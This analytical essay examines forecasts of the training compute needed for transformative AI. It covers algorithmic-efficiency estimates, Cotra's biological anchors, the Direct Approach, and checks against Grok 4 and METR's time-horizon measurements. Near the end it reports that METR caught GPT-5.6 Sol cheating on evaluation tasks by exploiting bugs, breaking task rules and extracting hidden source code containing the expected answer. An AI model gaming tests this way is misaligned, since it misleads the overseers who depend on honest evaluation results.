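| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | Yes |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7 | Yes |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | Apparently not |
| Total | About 3,360 | |

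The two changes whose benefits grow with scale make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from data or from innovations that the experiments did not cover.

The second row shows that a gain measured at one scale can be a poor guide to the gain at another. Before the Chinchilla study, developers followed a 2020 rule that put most additional compute into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how many times more compute that rule requires than Chinchilla's. It gives a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 46 at 10^25. At 10^36 FLOP, Davidson's median requirement, it would give about ten million, but the formula was fitted to real training runs and can't be trusted that far beyond them. Still, on the published-methods reading of "2020 algorithms", in which developers keep the old rule,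 the correct conversion factor might be millions of times larger than the one researchers can measure today. On the cheap-compute reading, the requirement already includes the corrected rule, so the forecaster should not count that gain again.

The experiments have considerable limits, most of which Gundlach and colleagues state. They trained small models for three days on eight older chips and extrapolated the results by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding fixed the error measured at 10^16 FLOP, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments also measure error on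 a fixed collection of text, so they can't detect gains from better data, and they leave out everything after 2023.

The general finding is better supported than the specific number. The Transformer's advantage grew within the range they tested, and a study of speech models they cite found the same pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for models of this size, but it gives a useful example of the consequences. The usual model sets capability equal to *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute, and calculates *A* by dividing capability by compute. Suppose that capability is really min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them, and that algorithms are already far ahead. If compute then grows tenfold, capability grows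 a hundredfold, and the usual calculation shows a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though nobody has improved them. If compute stops growing, capability stops growing too, however many new algorithms researchers invent.

A limit on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, because methods that show their value only at scale look unremarkable in small experiments. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the biggest ones had required large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

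### Compared with which algorithm?

Once gains depend on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the baseline, and two baselines can give different rates that are both correct. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that are identical except that each year's model uses more compute. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. But they are always twice as efficient as a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

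*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that the eight-month halving time is largely an artefact. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them larger, the 2024 study's method would still have recorded algorithmic progress every year.

For a requirement with a 2020 reference year, the baseline should be a Transformer, since GPT-3 was one. That baseline already includes the 352-fold gain over LSTMs, the largest item in the table, so the conversion should exclude it. The rest of Gundlach and colleagues' total is 3.7 × 2.6, or about ten, up to 2023, and some of that comes from changes made before 2020. Extending a rate of threefold a year forward from 2020 therefore assumes that later innovations will produce gains as large as the one-time switch to Transformers did, or that gains from data and later training will make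 up the difference.

The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough check on the Transformer period. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in early 2019. By early 2026, Karpathy could match its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 with the nanochat program, a roughly 600-fold fall in cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they give a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year. The breakdown is a guess by someone who says he is not an expert, and GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the comparison would miss gains that appear only at scale. But it shows how a large fall in cost can include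 a fairly modest gain in algorithmic efficiency.

### From 2020 to 2026

The table converts a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 into 2020 FLOP, using each main estimate as a constant rate over six years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six years | 10^27 FLOP in 2026, as 2020 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small language models | 1.57 | 15 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.68 (halving in 16 months) | 23 | 2.3 × 10^28 |
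| 2024 study of language models | 3 | 729 | 7.3 × 10^29 |
| Ho and colleagues, frontier models | 6 | 47,000 | 4.7 × 10^31 |
| Anson Ho's personal best guess | 10 | 1 million | 10^33 |
| Scher, catch-up, median | 16 | 17 million | 1.7 × 10^34 |
| Scher, catch-up, weighted average | 60 | 4.7 × 10^10 | 4.7 × 10^37 |

Because the annual rate compounds, small disagreements about it become large over time. Threefold and sixfold growth a year may seem close given the error bars on both, but after six years they differ by a factor of 64.

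In the bottom row, a single large training run in 2026 would exceed Davidson's median requirement for AGI by a factor of nearly 50. This mostly shows that the catch-up rate is the wrong one for this conversion. It describes how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls, and Scher's data begin only in 2023.

Even without the two catch-up rates, the conversion factor ranges from 15 to a million, almost five orders of magnitude. The two lowest estimates come from controlled comparisons, but one of them is for image recognition, and both leave out improvements that appear only in large models or in later stages of training. The higher estimates include more of those improvements, but they also include gains that won't carry over to TAI, such as those from choosing data to suit the tests. For a 2020 baseline that already uses Transformers, a rate near threefold is a reasonable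 central choice, but the resulting factor is uncertain by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude in either direction, which is too much to justify quoting effective compute to even one significant figure.

### Abilities with no exchange rate

All these conversions assume that the old method could match the new one with enough compute. If it can't, *f* is undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note in their formal definition. For example, the networks of 2006 might never have reached professional-level Go, however much compute they were given.

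Even a finite value can be useless in practice. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 10^32 FLOP to match the error of a Transformer trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the compute of Grok 4. The true figure could be much higher, because the estimate depends on LSTMs continuing to improve at the same rate up to a size tens of millions of times larger than any in the experiments.

Some improvements add an ability that the old method lacks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that several important advances, including training models on images as well as text and connecting them to software tools, can't sensibly be measured as efficiency gains. A model that receives only text won't learn to read an X-ray however long it trains. For that task, the compute-equivalent gain from adding images is undefined, while for a written exam it may be close to one.

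Other innovations leave results at small scale unchanged and prevent failure at large scale. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of recent work on model design. As models grow, parameter updates can become unstable, memory runs out, and communication between chips becomes too slow. A technique that solves one of these problems might have a gain of exactly one, meaning no improvement, up to 10^22 FLOP and no defined gain beyond that, because the older recipe no longer trains. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would therefore show no benefit from the technique.

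Long documents are a similar case. The original Transformer could in principle process a text of any length, but according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, its memory requirements would leave the processors almost entirely idle beyond a fairly short length. The number of operations would be finite, but no developer could afford the machine time. Later designs removed most of this obstacle, but the paper's author knows of no good estimate of the equivalent gain in compute.

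These cases matter for a forecast because TAI may well depend on such abilities. An AI managing a months-long research project has to track far more text than a 2020 model could hold. If 2020 methods could never have learned to do this, the requirement in 2020 FLOP is infinite, and a developer in 2035 could build TAI without effective compute ever reaching the threshold.

We can't always tell from test scores whether a gain is very large or undefined. Ho and Berg could estimate how much compute would match the gain from reasoning models because the older GPT models were already improving on the same tests, which gave them a curve to extend. If every older model scores zero, there is no curve, and we can't tell from the scores whether the old method might start to succeed with ten times as much compute or might never succeed.

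## How the requirement has been estimated

Forecasters can estimate the requirement only indirectly. Cotra compares training an AI with the processes that produced human intelligence. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) extrapolates the falling error of language models to the point where a reader could no longer tell their output from a person's. Both methods can give a figure near 10^35 FLOP, which is Cotra's median guess at the least compute that would be enough, but a rough upper bound for Barnett and Besiroglu.

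### A brain-sized network

Most of Cotra's distribution describes a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain. She estimates the cost of training it as

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

*F* is the compute the model uses per subjective second, and *H* is the effective horizon length, also in subjective seconds. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. People read three or four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words.

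Cotra's central value for *F*, the computation the model does per second at human speed, is 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. She derives *P*, the number of parameters, from *F*. In the networks of 2020, each parameter took part in about 1 to 100 operations per run, and a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Each parameter would therefore account for 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second. Cotra divides *F* by about 30 operations a second per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

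For the data, she uses an exponent α of 0.8 and, in a worked example, a *K* of 1,700. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the calculation is:

- data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14, or about two per parameter
- compute per data point: 10^16 × 32 = 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP
- total: about 2 × 10^32 FLOP

A horizon of 8.8 hours gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP, and a horizon of one year gives 2 × 10^38. Cotra's own medians for these three cases are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38. She combines probability distributions for the terms, so multiplying their central values doesn't reproduce her medians exactly.

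Because *P* rises with *F*, a tenfold error in the speed of the brain changes the total by a factor of about 60. The exponent has a smaller effect, though its value is uncertain. Statistical theory suggests 1, and the experiments available in 2020 gave values from 0.37 to 1.39. If we hold fixed the data that a model of GPT-3's size needs, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 makes the total only about four times larger.

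### How long the model must wait for feedback

The horizon is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible, and the estimated compute requirement is proportional to it.

Predicting the next word has a very short horizon, because each prediction can be checked immediately against the actual word. A model that handles customer-service calls needs a horizon of at most a few minutes, the length of a call. Cotra expects a transformative model to need a longer horizon, because it would have to learn unfamiliar work about as efficiently as a person does. Gradient descent is far less efficient than human learning. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, a game that professionals master in a few years.

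Ajeya Cotra doubts that researchers could soon write a much better learning rule by hand. Developers would instead have to train a model to be good at learning, which is called meta-learning. To test whether a change had made the model a better learner, they would have to let it learn something difficult, which could take a long time. Natural selection improved the same ability in animals, and each of its trials lasted a generation, probably several months or years on average.

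To check whether this explains the limited success of meta-learning by 2020, Cotra estimates the cost of a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person. She assumes 3 billion parameters, a size between a bee's brain and a mouse's, and a horizon of one hour. The result is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million, so it isn't surprising that nobody had built one. (The formula as printed would give about 4 × 10^26, because it has the model's speed where the number of parameters should be.)

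She also gives several reasons why the horizon might be shorter:

- People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework.
- Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together, and then train the model to reach the same conclusion directly. DeepMind's game-playing programs learned in a similar way.
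- Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. A model that has really learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length.
- The long-horizon part of a task may be small. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

A real task would mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, developers devote a share *q* of the data to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if *q* is 80% and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if *q* is 20%.

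This affects what it means to fix the year, because Cotra expects researchers to be better at shortening horizons in 2030 or 2040 than they were in 2020. She says a more accurate model would shift probability towards short horizons over time. Her forecast instead uses a steady halving rate, based mainly on image classifiers. An image classifier gets feedback on every picture, so progress in image classification can't show how much developers might save by shortening a horizon from months to minutes.

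### The six anchors

Three of Cotra's six biological anchors use the short, medium and long horizons. The other three use the human genome, a human lifetime and all of evolution. Each weight in the table is her probability that the anchor describes the minimum compute needed for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
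| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
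| Evolution | The computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | None | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary of the report gives slightly different medians: 10^32 for the short horizon, 10^37 for the long horizon and 10^33 for the genome. It also swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. These differences hardly affect the overall median, which falls within the medium-horizon anchor either way. For the same reason, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a forecaster could drop every other anchor and get almost the same result. That answers the objection that some of the anchors are strange, but it also means the forecast depends mainly on whether the medium-horizon anchor is right.

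The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs by age 32. Cotra multiplies this by about a thousand, partly because models need much more experience than people do, and calls the size of the increase somewhat arbitrary. Even after the increase, the anchor implies a substantial chance that a training run of AlphaStar's size, about 10^23 FLOP, could already have produced transformative AI. Cotra thinks some company would have noticed if so, and she therefore rules out values below 10^23 FLOP and discounts those up to 10^27 for all the anchors. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moves its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

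**Genome.** The genome's roughly 750 million bytes are enough to specify how a brain develops and learns. If developers could find an equally compact design, they would have far fewer parameters to train. Cotra is sceptical because each parameter would have to control millions of times more computation than in an ordinary network. The mouse genome is also about as large as ours, so this anchor implies that a model that learns video games would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, but researchers had tried to build such models without success.

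Cotra treats the long-horizon anchor as the cautious default because it assumes that developers find no shortcuts. She puts the probability that that much compute or less would be enough at 80%, but could understand someone who said one third. At one third, the median requirement would be above the long-horizon anchor, if it were finite at all. No experiment in 2020 could have settled this disagreement, because it concerned training runs many orders of magnitude larger than any that existed.

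Barnett and Besiroglu object that the framework has too many free variables, and that forecasters can't test it on past systems because it usually makes no predictions about AI below human level. The second objection is slightly too strong, because Cotra's comparison with animals implies that the models of 2020 should have been much less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and her video-game estimate gives a requirement for a specific ability. The animal comparison is still hard to test, because people can argue indefinitely about whether GPT-3 was more capable than a bee.

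### Can a biological figure have a date?

The brain and evolution don't depend on what researchers know, so each anchor needs a further assumption to turn it into an estimate of the compute required with 2020 knowledge.

In Cotra's three neural-network anchors, the penalty for human designs, the number of operations per parameter and the amount of data per parameter all reflect the methods of the time. Updating them can raise the requirement, even when the update comes from a discovery that made training more efficient. The Chinchilla study found that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter. If each token counts as a data point, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 data points, about nine times as many as Cotra's formula gives.

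Cotra's formula takes the size of the model from the brain. Developers who followed the Chinchilla scaling results would reach the same ability with a smaller model and more data. Cotra's figure is therefore the compute needed to train a network of a given size, which matches the compute needed for a given ability only if that ability requires a brain-sized network. A forecaster who updates the data term has to reconsider the model size as well.

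The lifetime anchor's thousandfold penalty is specific to 2020. In choosing it, Cotra drew partly on a comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human versions tended to be three to five orders of magnitude more costly to make. This supports applying some penalty, but it gives little basis for estimating how the penalty should change between 2020 and 2025.

The evolution anchor is the hardest to tie to a particular year's algorithms. Cotra assumes that nervous systems have existed for about 10^16 seconds, and that at any time about 10^21 animals were alive, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. Nothing in the calculation is specific to 2020, so in 2010 it would have given the same answer for 2010 algorithms. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, that requirement would have fallen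 to about 6 × 10^39 FLOP by 2020, which contradicts the estimate of 10^41 FLOP for 2020 algorithms.

Forecasters' estimates can agree only if each forecaster judges how good the algorithms of the day are compared with natural selection. Cotra thinks researchers could improve on evolution, for instance by simulating smaller populations or testing directly for intelligence. She still leaves the median at 10^41 to compensate for compute she hasn't counted, and calls this "an easy fudge", though her distribution allows for lower values.

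*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews criticisms of this anchor and points out that critics often confuse the computation evolution performed with the computation people would need to evolve intelligence in a simulation with modern technology. A reference year applies only to the simulation, although the evidence for estimating a figure comes from natural evolution alone.

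The critics' corrections vary enormously:

| Criticism | Effect on the estimate of 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Add the cost of a simple simulated environment | Adds between 5 × 10^27 and at least 4 × 10^29, which is negligible |
| Simulate every molecule on Earth | Raises it to 10^60 |
| Convert all the sunlight reaching Earth into computation at the greatest efficiency physics allows | Raises it to 10^45 |
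| Allow for luck, since only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to do the estimating | Raises it by up to a factor of a million |

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to narrow down the compute needed to simulate the environment but gave up because they couldn't establish how detailed the simulation has to be. They made more progress with an estimate based on sunlight. If living things turned energy into computation only as efficiently as the human brain does, the total would be 6 × 10^40 FLOP. With the efficiency of the whole human body, it would be 2 × 10^40, which they propose as an upper bound. This is a useful check on Cotra's arithmetic, but it moves the anchor by less than one order of magnitude, and the anchor has only a tenth of the weight.

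The evolution anchor is more useful as a loose upper bound. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's training run was equivalent to less than a second of evolution, which should have produced something like the earliest jellyfish. Modern training methods clearly do better than that on some tasks. She therefore puts only a 10% probability on the requirement exceeding this anchor, though she thinks 25% would be defensible.

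### The Direct Approach

Scaling laws predict a model's error, but not how low that error must be for TAI. According to *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the post in which Barnett introduced the Direct Approach, Cotra considered extrapolating the performance of existing models but rejected the idea because it was unclear which measure to use. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring how much of a model's writing an expert has to read to tell it apart from a human expert's.

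One argument is that if no judge can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert, since a judge could use any lack of competence to tell them apart. The reverse isn't true, because a Go program can play much better than people and still be easy to recognise.

The scaling law makes this measurable. It divides a model's error into a part that no model can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable, and a removable part, *d*. The removable part also tells us how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge, on average, about whether a person or the model wrote it. A judge who starts undecided and stops on reaching 90% confidence needs about 1.76/*d* tokens. Human judges overlook much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this by a slowdown factor *s*:

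**k = 1.76 × s / d**

Here *k* is the average number of tokens a human judge needs. To estimate the requirement, a forecaster chooses *k*, solves for *d*, and uses the scaling law to find the compute at which the removable error falls to *d*.

Epoch AI's interactive version of the method treats scientific research as a transformative task and bases *k* on the length of a scientific paper. It puts *k* between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. Its median slowdown is 53, so the removable error must fall to 1.76 × 53 / 21,000, or about 0.0044 per token. With Epoch AI's values for the Chinchilla scaling law, a model reaches that error at about 5 × 10^34 FLOP.

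Barnett reached his own estimate less formally. Under the same scaling law, an ideal judge could recognise Chinchilla's writing after about eight tokens. A reader who thinks Chinchilla stays coherent for the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, is in effect assuming a slowdown of 10 to 50 relative to that judge. Barnett extended the curves for those slowdowns to the length of a scientific paper and concluded that TAI would need 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He set 10^40 FLOP as a reasonable hard upper bound.

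The algorithms assumed by the Direct Approach are easier to date than those assumed by any of the biological anchors, because its scaling law describes one training recipe from one year, 2022. The Direct Approach fits the published-methods reading almost exactly, since its hypothetical developers only scale up Chinchilla. Epoch AI describes the requirement as one for 2023 algorithms, but nothing in the calculation changes between 2022 and 2023.

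### Why it gives an upper bound

Imitating people perfectly is an inefficient way to become competent. A model has to reproduce every habit of human writing, including those that don't affect the quality of the work, and developers may find a way to automate good reasoning with less compute. The method therefore estimates an upper bound on the compute required.

Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound, and guesses that it is at most a few orders of magnitude too high if current kinds of language models remain the main approach. Its model turns the bound into a central estimate by multiplying the bound's distance above 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. This lowers 5 × 10^34 to about 10^32. Epoch AI doesn't derive the fraction, so the reduction of nearly three orders of magnitude depends on a judgement about how wasteful imitation is.

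Even the upper bound holds only if the inputs are right, and small changes in them have very large effects. Starting from the central values above, the formula gives:

| Change | Requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 10^34.7 |
| The text must be ten times longer | 10^41.2 |
| Judges are ten times slower | 10^28.2 |
| Both exponents in the scaling law are higher by 0.05 | 10^29.9 |
| Both exponents are lower by 0.05 | 10^41.4 |

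A change of 0.05 is one standard deviation in Epoch AI's model. The range for *k* alone moves the requirement by about 13 orders of magnitude. Barnett criticises Cotra for a distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the Direct Approach doesn't obviously do better. It has fewer inputs, though, and researchers could measure one of the most important. Barnett and Besiroglu propose experiments to find out how much slower people are than an ideal judge at distinguishing human work from a model's. Without such data, Epoch AI took its slowdown factor from an internal poll.

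The choice of scaling law matters more for longer texts. The reducible error has to fall below 0.005, so a mistake of even 0.01 in the estimate of the irreducible error would make the calculation meaningless. The law would also have to hold for about 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla's training run, and even further beyond the smaller runs used to fit it.

A different problem, raised by a commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, is that scaling laws treat all data alike. Developers may already have trained their models on every scientific paper they could find, and adding other web text might keep lowering the average error without making the models better at science. Barnett accepts that the Chinchilla law, which was derived from internet text, may be a poor guide to scientific reasoning, and that the method needs scaling laws for better data. Until those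 exist, the method may give a bound on the compute needed to imitate internet text rather than to do research.

It is also doubtful that writing a convincing paper amounts to doing science. Barnett argues that whatever produces high-quality, non-fraudulent papers must have carried out all the essential steps. That is reasonable if the judge can repeat the experiments, but a judge who only reads the text might accept a well-written account of an experiment that never took place. Barnett thought the most likely outcome was that the approach would prove useless for forecasting TAI, though he expected the existing models to be even worse.

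### Which estimates are independent

The estimates in the table below look as if they could be compared directly, but they refer to different years and different achievements.

| Estimate | Algorithms | What the figure describes | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Median for the least compute that would train one transformative model | About 10^35 |
| Davidson | 2020 | The same, for AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks | About 10^36 |
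| Epoch AI, before rescaling | 2022 | Compute at which imitation would pass for expert work | 5 × 10^34 |
| Epoch AI, after rescaling | 2022 | The same, reduced because imitation is wasteful | About 10^32 |
| Barnett's judgement | 2022 | Central range for TAI | 10^30 to 10^35 |

Davidson took Cotra's median and added one order of magnitude for a harder target, so his median provides no further evidence. His model takes the requirement as an input and would work equally well with any other figure. A commenter on Barnett's post points out that forecasters can put the results of the Direct Approach straight into the model. Karnofsky's forecast also draws on Cotra's requirement. Kokotajlo keeps the rest of Cotra's model but replaces her probability for 10^35 FLOP with his own, so his estimate is a second opinion based on much the same evidence.

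The Direct Approach is largely independent of Cotra's method because it doesn't use the brain's speed, the genome or evolution. But both methods extrapolate from how neural networks improve with more parameters and data, so both would be wrong if that pattern broke down. Both also require someone to judge how long a task TAI must be able to handle. Making the task ten times longer multiplies the compute required by ten in Cotra's formula and by about three million in the Direct Approach. Their central figures are therefore close only for particular task lengths, and a forecaster who believes that TAI must manage projects lasting years would get very different answers from the two methods.

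Converting the figures to the same year changes them less. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which seemed a reasonable central choice for language models, a requirement with 2022 algorithms is about nine times higher with 2020 algorithms. Barnett's range then becomes roughly 10^31 to 10^36 FLOP, which includes both Cotra's median and Davidson's. The ranges are so wide that this overlap is only weak evidence that any of the estimates is right.

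## Checking the threshold against models that exist

Trained models provide a check that doesn't depend on brain comparisons. If a developer has already trained a model with more effective compute than the estimated threshold, and the model isn't transformative, the estimate is probably too low.

### The largest known training run

The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4. xAI released the model in July 2025, and a year later Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known. A developer has probably done a larger run since without publishing the figure. At the usual growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters estimate the chance that somebody will reach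 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. At the same growth rate, the largest run would have reached that level about five months after Grok 4.

Compute estimates for some other recent models are less reliable. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 "Speculative" because it rests on guesses about how Anthropic scaled up its earlier models. Epoch AI inferred the compute for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, so using those estimates here would make the check circular. But the check need not rest on Grok 4 alone, since Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 on current trends. If none of them is transformative, one developer's mistakes are unlikely to be the reason.

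### Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP

To compare Grok 4 with Cotra's anchors, a forecaster multiplies its compute by five years of algorithmic progress. The result depends on the annual rate:

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Grok 4 in 2020 FLOP | Above the lifetime median (10^28)? | Above the short-horizon median (10^31)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's assumption) | 2 × 10^27 | No | No |
| 1.57 times (experiments on small language models) | 5 × 10^27 | No | No |
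| 3 times | 1.2 × 10^29 | Yes | No |
| 6 times | 4 × 10^30 | Yes | No |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^31 | Yes | Yes |

At a rate of threefold a year, the central choice for language models, Grok 4 used about twelve times the median compute for the lifetime anchor but only about a hundredth of the median for the short-horizon anchor. If Grok 4 isn't transformative, that is evidence against the lifetime anchor. At Cotra's own rate, Grok 4 used a fifth of the lifetime median, so there is no such evidence.

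Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of her probability, so ruling it out would hardly change her forecast. If a model had reached 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms without being transformative, that would remove most of the lifetime anchor's weight and half of the short-horizon anchor's 20%, or about 15% of her total probability. The new median would be roughly the old 57th percentile, which is probably still within the medium-horizon anchor.

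This stronger test may come soon. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the largest run will pass 10^31 FLOP in early 2027. If algorithmic efficiency has instead been growing sixfold a year, the largest run already passed that level in late 2025.

A disappointing model doesn't refute an anchor outright. Each anchor has a spread around its median, so the lifetime anchor still allows for a requirement of 10^30 FLOP. Cotra also assumes that developers have suitable data and training environments, which xAI may not have had.

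*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes further and argues that results from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, rule out the short-horizon anchor, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and AGI hasn't arrived. But this confuses Cotra's effective horizon, which concerns feedback during training, with what METR measures, which is the length of task a finished model can do. Language models get feedback on every word in pretraining, yet they can now do some tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to longer work, as the short-horizon anchor requires. Developers have also used reinforcement learning on longer tasks, so the evidence is mixed, but it doesn't rule out the anchor.

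### Whether current models already count

The check assumes that existing models aren't transformative. They clearly aren't by Cotra's standard of 20–30% annual growth, and they also fall short of definitions based on ability, though by a smaller margin. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

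OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The company's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models.

AI may already have a large effect on AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, so outsiders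 can't check the conclusion. Even if it is correct, doubling the pace is far from automating essentially all of the research, which Karnofsky's definition requires. Under Open Philanthropy's definition, the transition might already be locked in without anybody being able to tell.

If the newest models count as transformative, their training compute sets an upper limit on the requirement instead of a lower one. Suppose such a model took 10^28 FLOP to train in 2026, a figure invented for this example. In 2020 terms that is 7 × 10^30 FLOP at threefold a year and 5 × 10^32 at sixfold, so Cotra's median of 10^35 would be at least two orders of magnitude too high. Depending on the definition of TAI, the same training run can therefore be evidence that her median is too low or that it is far too high.

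### METR's time horizon

Many forecasters now avoid the conversion to 2020 terms by stating the threshold as an observable ability. For example, Cotra, now at METR, forecasts progress in time horizons in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR gives people and models the same set of tasks, mostly in software. It records how long the people take, then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified notation, the curve is

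**P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)**

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and *h* is 16 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, 90% on tasks of just under two hours, and 99% on ten-minute tasks. The same model therefore has a horizon of 16 hours or ten minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be.

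These numbers resemble those of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at four hours. The 50% horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Most forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months.

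METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable when they are made with the tasks it used for Mythos. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so few were hard enough for the best models to fail.

Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs or break the rules of a task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup.

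In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". One new task was to design an evaluation that METR could use. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on programming tasks may therefore overstate how close models are to automating research.

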